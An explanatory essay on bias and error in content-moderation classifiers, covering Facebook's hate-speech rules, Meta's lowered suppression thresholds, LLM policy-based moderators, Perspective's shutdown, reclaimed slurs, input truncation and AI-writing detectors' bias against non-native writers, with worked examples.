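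Imagine a forum where two groups write 1,000 posts each. Group A's posts include 40 with swear words and 10 that politely repeat a demeaning stereotype. Group B's include 10 with swear words and 40 with stereotypes. The forum's classifier makes no mistakes:

| The forum's rule | Group A posts removed | Group B posts removed | Classifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swearing | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| No demeaning stereotypes | 10 | 40 | 0 |

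An auditor who compares error rates will find nothing wrong under either rule, because the gap appears only in the selection rates. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on the forum's reasons for its rule.

### Facebook's protected categories

In 2017, Facebook used a training slide to quiz its content reviewers on which of three groups it protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) reported from internal documents that the correct answer was white men.

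Facebook deleted attacks on groups defined by "protected categories", such as race, sex or religion. A group defined by two protected categories was also protected, but a group defined by a protected category and any other trait was not. "White men" were protected because the term combines race and sex, while "black children" and "female drivers" were not, because age and driving were not protected categories. A US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims stayed up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. Facebook deleted a Black activist's post calling all white people racist and disabled her account for seven days.

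The company wanted a single rule that reviewers could apply worldwide. It allowed free speech about subgroups such as female drivers by default because they had not seemed especially sensitive. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such a colour-blind rule protects the people who need it least. More consistent reviewers would not have helped black children, since they would only have applied the rule more faithfully. A classifier trained on those reviewers' decisions would have learned the rule too. Gorwa and colleagues warn that automation can entrench an unjust rule by applying it quickly and everywhere.

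Facebook responded by adding age to its list of protected categories. But an attack on poor children was still acceptable, according to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, because the company had not changed how categories combined. A different rule could have protected anyone attacked for their race, whatever else the attacker mentioned.

The same investigation helps to separate bad rules from bad enforcement. ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that readers thought were wrong. Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions. In the other eight cases, either its reviewers had not judged the post or the company lacked the information to respond. Better-trained reviewers might have avoided the 22 mistakes, but Facebook would have to change its rules to reverse the 19 decisions it defended. The figures are not an error rate, because readers sent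 in only decisions they disputed.

Some rules disadvantage a group without mentioning identity. Facebook once banned praise for violent resistance to occupation by an internationally recognised state. The ban applied to every user, but it most affected people in disputed territories such as Kashmir, Western Sahara and the Palestinian territories. A former head of content policy explained that the company hadn't wanted to decide who was a freedom fighter. Facebook had dropped the rule by the time Angwin and Grassegger wrote about it.

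### Treating some attacks as worse than others

In mid-2019, Facebook began letting software delete hate speech without human review. The software treated contempt for white people like contempt for people of any other race. Describing discrimination often involves criticising white people, and the software often deleted posts that did so, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, two of the three derogatory terms that the software removed most often were insults for white people.

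Facebook then scored different kinds of attack by how much harm it thought they did, and its software gave "Gay people are disgusting" a higher priority than "Men are pigs". The company stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, although these still broke the rules and users could report them. The change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day.

Facebook's old system treated attacks on all races alike and put people who discussed racism at a disadvantage. The new one reduces that disadvantage by treating attacks differently according to their target. Facebook justified the change by saying that hate speech against under-represented groups can do the most harm. New Haven faced a similar choice over its firefighters' exam, where avoiding one kind of unequal treatment meant introducing another.

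It is hard to judge whether the change worked because Facebook did not collect information on whether it removed more content from some groups than from others. The 10,000 posts could have come from any group. Changing the priorities also does not help when a post that attacks nobody is flagged as hate speech. In November 2020, Instagram, which Facebook owns, told a man that he had broken its hate speech rules by asking people to thank a Black woman for saving the country.

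Meta, formerly Facebook, changed its hateful-conduct rules again in January 2025. The Oversight Board later asked it to assess the effects on human rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. An auditor comparing figures from before and after such a change has to apply the same version of the rules to both periods, or the new rules will look like a change in accuracy.

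### Meta's lower cut-off for Palestinian comments

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta made its automatic filters stricter. The comments kept appearing, and a Meta manager said they came especially from the Palestinian territories, so the company tightened the filters again, but only there. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) revealed the change in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, along with objections that employees raised in an internal forum for Muslim staff.

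Meta's software normally had to be 80% confident that a comment was hostile before suppressing it. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* describes a first change that lowered this threshold to 40%. The threshold for the Palestinian market fell to 25%, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

A cut-off implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Say that wrongly suppressing a comment does harm *W*, leaving up a comment that breaks the rules does harm *H*, and the comment has probability *p* of breaking them. Suppressing it does less expected harm than leaving it up when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

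*p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*)

A cut-off of 80% is right if a wrongful suppression is four times as bad as a missed violation, and a cut-off of 25% is right if it is a third as bad. Lowering the cut-off from 80% to 25% therefore reduced the relative weight of a wrongful suppression by a factor of 12.

The following invented figures show what this can do to 2,000 comments. Of these, 100 have an average probability of 90% of breaking the rules, 200 an average of 60%, 300 an average of 30%, and the other 1,400 an average of 5%:

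| Cut-off | Comments suppressed | Of these, break the rules | Of these, harmless | Share of all harmless comments suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 300 | 210 | 90 | 5.5% |
| 25% | 600 | 300 | 300 | 18.4% |

The last reduction suppresses 90 more comments that break the rules and 210 more that don't.

A surge in abuse doesn't by itself justify a lower cut-off. If the scores are accurate probabilities, more abusive comments mean more high scores, and the old cut-off will catch them. If each missed comment does more harm during a war, that could justify a lower cut-off across the region. But a lower one for Palestinians alone would need evidence that their comments were more harmful than other comments with the same scores.

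Another possible justification is that the scores were too low for Palestinian Arabic, a dialect that Meta's tools had performed poorly on. If comments with a score of 25% broke the rules 80% of the time, the lower cut-off would have corrected an error. Meta could have checked this by asking speakers of the dialect to label a random sample of comments with scores between 25% and 80%. However, a classifier that performs poorly on a dialect can also score harmless comments too high, in which case a lower cut-off makes the problem worse.

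Meta described its measures differently to the Oversight Board, saying it had lowered the cut-offs for hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Journal and Meta may have been describing different measures, since the Journal wrote about comments on Instagram and the Board was reviewing the removal of posts.

According to PBS, the Board concluded that the lower cut-offs had made wrongful removals more likely, and noted that Meta had not restored the old ones by 11 December. That month, Human Rights Watch (2023) documented a pattern of wrongful removals of peaceful posts supporting Palestine, and blamed Meta's policies, inconsistent enforcement and overreliance on automated tools. These causes overlap, so a collection of cases can't show how many removals the lower cut-offs produced. Meta could work that out by listing the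 posts it removed with scores between the new and old cut-offs and having people review a sample.

### From trained scores to written policies

A conventional classifier learns what counts as offensive from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the definition requires new examples. An early version of OpenAI's moderation tool classed the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct such errors, Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences that put the names of groups and objects into the same hostile templates. They labelled a sentence hateful if it called a group of people selfish, but not if it called a black blanket selfish. The tool's average score on a combined measure of precision and coverage for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

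A language model can instead read the platform's policy along with each post. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a text and a written rule, and calculates the probability that the answer to whether the text breaks the rule is "Yes". The platform removes the text if that probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5. The platform can change the rule by editing a sentence, without relabelling data or retraining the model.

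Running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so, according to Kath and colleagues, companies typically use smaller classifiers for most content and language models for difficult cases. The smaller classifier then determines whose posts get the language model's more accurate review. If it misclassifies posts in a dialect with high confidence and removes them at once, they never reach the language model. An auditor therefore needs to test the whole sequence, including posts removed at the first stage.

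Written policies also have to deal with people who avoid explicit insults. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment to the Oversight Board from a group that fights online antisemitism, describes posts that use a juice-box emoji to refer to Jews because the words sound alike. A policy under which the model ignores any post without an explicit insult would protect harmless speech but also let these posts through. In their statement on Meta's plans, Aswad and colleagues ask the company to regularly audit how its models actually perform and publish the results for different cultures and conflict zones.

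### What the closure of Perspective removes

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and both websites and researchers relied on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 61 of them, researchers used its scores to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training text. A model trained on text filtered with Perspective could score well on Perspective even if both shared the same mistakes.

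Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was a design choice. Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but it instructed raters to count a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that nobody would leave over could therefore count. Other research found that toxic posts sometimes attract replies and keep people reading, which casts doubt on the link between toxicity and leaving.

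The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and many researchers then counted anything above 0.7 as toxic. If 0.7 means a 70% chance in that balanced collection, the odds there are 7 to 3. On a website where 5% of comments are toxic, those odds have to be multiplied by 5/95, which gives

(0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.12

The same score can mean a probability of about 11% that a comment is toxic in one setting and 50% on a website where 30% of comments are toxic. A single cut-off can also treat languages differently. In an earlier study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so a cut-off of 0.7 would catch only the English one.

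Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without labelling the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models also changed. Anyone who compared a new language model's score with an older one's published score might have mistaken the effect of retraining the classifier for an improvement in the language model.

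Hartmann and colleagues point out that written policies move the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people keep no better records of prompts than they did of models. OpenAI's free moderation service keeps the same name when the model behind it changes. A platform should therefore save the exact prompt, model version and cut-off behind each decision, or it won't be able to tell later which of them caused a gap.

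Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can study the tool after its closure. They also note that Jigsaw documented Perspective unusually well. That openness is partly why the list of known faults is long, and the list doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its less open competitors.

### Can a better prompt protect reclaimed slurs?

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of a written policy because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. In the November 2026 audit of 300 posts described earlier, Chance and Chang tested nine systems, including Perspective. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled it as reclaimed or derogatory.

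Agreement between each system and the majority of raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to their prompts.

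The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It was built to judge requests to chatbots, but the researchers gave it ordinary posts, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job, though it does show the risk of reusing a moderation tool in a new setting. The written policy for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Reclaimed use among members of a group shouldn't meet that definition, but the model often flagged it, mostly under the same heading as real attacks. Evaluating a system therefore requires testing its decisions as well as reading its policy.

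Chance and Chang then changed ShieldGemma's instructions to state that reclaimed language does not break the hate speech rule. Its *F1* score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 is high only if most of the posts the system labels as reclaimed really are, and it recognises most of the reclaimed posts.

This was the largest improvement in the audit, but it may come mainly from leniency. The new sentence lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the system became more permissive without becoming better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts hints at some improvement in telling them apart, though averages can't settle it. F1 is also a generous measure here. A program that called all 300 posts reclaimed would recognise every reclaimed post and be right 59% of the time,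 for an F1 of

2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) = 0.74

That is higher than ShieldGemma's improved result, although such a program would never catch an attack.

A platform can find out whether a new prompt improves judgement by comparing it with the old prompt at a more lenient cut-off. In these invented results, it doesn't:

| | Reclaimed uses flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, cut-off 0.50 | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
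| New prompt, cut-off 0.50 | 45 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Old prompt, cut-off 0.65 | 45 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The new prompt flags 25 fewer reclaimed uses but also catches 10 fewer attacks, and raising the cut-off would have done the same. The new prompt would have been an improvement if it had still caught 88 attacks.

Among other models, definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models also repeated the new definitions in their explanations, whichever answer they gave. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why uses of the n-word were *derogatory*. An explanation that uses the policy's words is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

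The longer prompt told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. On a real platform, the model often won't know who wrote a post or to whom, and rewording the prompt can't supply that information. Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and involving the affected communities in setting the policy.

The audit used only 100 posts per slur, so a measured rate of 50% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. It covered only English posts and tested only one set of added definitions. Most of the models date from 2024, and much more capable ones are now available, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. A platform could repeat the test on its own posts in a few days, once it has found raters.

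### How much of a post the classifier reads

Other software determines how much of the content a classifier receives. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation did not mention. Text beyond that limit, such as an insult or a sentence making clear that the commenter was quoting someone else, would not have affected the score.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, looked for such effects in MTikGuard, a research system, not used by TikTok itself, that classifies TikTok clips as safe or harmful for children. MTikGuard analyses video frames, a transcript of the speech and any text on the screen. It joins the transcript and screen text and keeps only the first 64 *word pieces*, which are words or parts of words.

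The researchers rebuilt the system and ran it on 790 clips, 482 in Vietnamese and 234 in English. Software could not identify the language of the other 74. The limit kept a median of 57.4% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76.2% in English ones. The difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly after correction for multiple tests.

Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to the way the software splits words. Vietnamese text produced 6.9% more pieces per character, and the amount of text did not differ significantly between the languages. But 6.9% is too small to explain most of the gap. If a clip keeps 76.2% of its text after a cut at 64 pieces, it had about 84 pieces to begin with:

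| | Pieces in the median clip | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84 | 76.2% |
| English, if each character produced 6.9% more pieces | 90 | about 71% |
| Vietnamese | 111 | 57.4% |

Splitting accounts for about 5 of the 19 percentage points. To reach 111 pieces, the median Vietnamese clip would also need about 24% more text. Longer transcripts may therefore be the main cause, even though the difference in text length wasn't statistically significant. This calculation is rough because it combines separate medians, but the researchers could check it by reporting character counts for clips near the median.

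The remedy depends on the cause. If word splitting were responsible, a different method of splitting Vietnamese words would help. If Vietnamese clips contain more text, the developer needs to raise the limit or choose passages from the whole clip instead of keeping only the beginning.

It is also unclear whether the lost text changed any decisions. The system wrongly flagged 9.9% of safe Vietnamese clips and 8.7% of safe English ones. The largest gap, 7.97 percentage points, was between English clips and those whose language the software couldn't identify. The system wrongly flagged 4 of 46 safe English clips and 2 of 12 safe unidentified ones, and the gap was far from statistically significant. With so few clips, a test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the system had wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe clips in the unidentified group.

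Other results suggest that text played a minor part. When Subasi and Chudziak removed either the speech or the screen text, no group's error rates changed by more than about two points. When they removed the video, the system flagged everything. If the system relied mostly on pictures, losing part of a transcript might matter little here, but the same limit could do much more harm in a classifier that depends on words.

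Subasi and Chudziak recommend testing the earlier stages of a system as well as its decisions, because every clip can be used to measure how much text the system keeps, but only safe clips can be used to measure wrong flags. The earlier stages are therefore a good place to look for a possible cause. To show that the text limit affects decisions, the developer has to retrain the system with a higher limit and check whether any decisions change. The researchers have not done this.

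### AI-writing detectors and non-native English

Schools and publishers use another kind of content classifier to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many early detectors relied on a signal called *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

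perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their texts have low perplexity, and a detector might flag any text that scores below, say, 30. But people who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which also lowers perplexity. A student whose essay scores 20 would be accused of using a language model even if she wrote every word herself.

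*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by US eighth-graders. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the essays while keeping the students' ideas. Richer vocabulary in the TOEFL essays lowered the share flagged to about 12%, and simpler wording in the American essays raised it to about 57%. This is good evidence that word choice drove the gap. It also means the detectors were more likely to flag plain essays that students wrote themselves than essays that AI had polished. The study was small, though, and compared essays by different age groups on different tasks.

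Later tests show that a detector doesn't have to have this bias. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues built detectors from essays written for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. The detectors combined perplexity with other features of the language. In their tests, the detectors were almost perfectly accurate and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. Perplexity, which caused the bias found in 2023, can thus be useful alongside other features in a detector built for the kind of writing it will classify.

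That result doesn't hold for every product. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) compared detectors on essays by English learners and native speakers, and on matching texts by language models. A writer's level of English and language environment consistently affected the detectors' accuracy, while the effects of gender and field of study varied between detectors.

A school considering an AI-writing detector can test it on essays that students wrote by hand under supervision, without AI. If it flags 1 of 200 essays by native speakers and 12 of 200 by non-native speakers, the false-positive rates are 0.5% and 6%. Raising the cut-off for everyone might reduce both rates, but the detector would miss more AI-written work. The school could also stop treating a flag as proof of cheating and ask the student to explain the essay or show earlier drafts.
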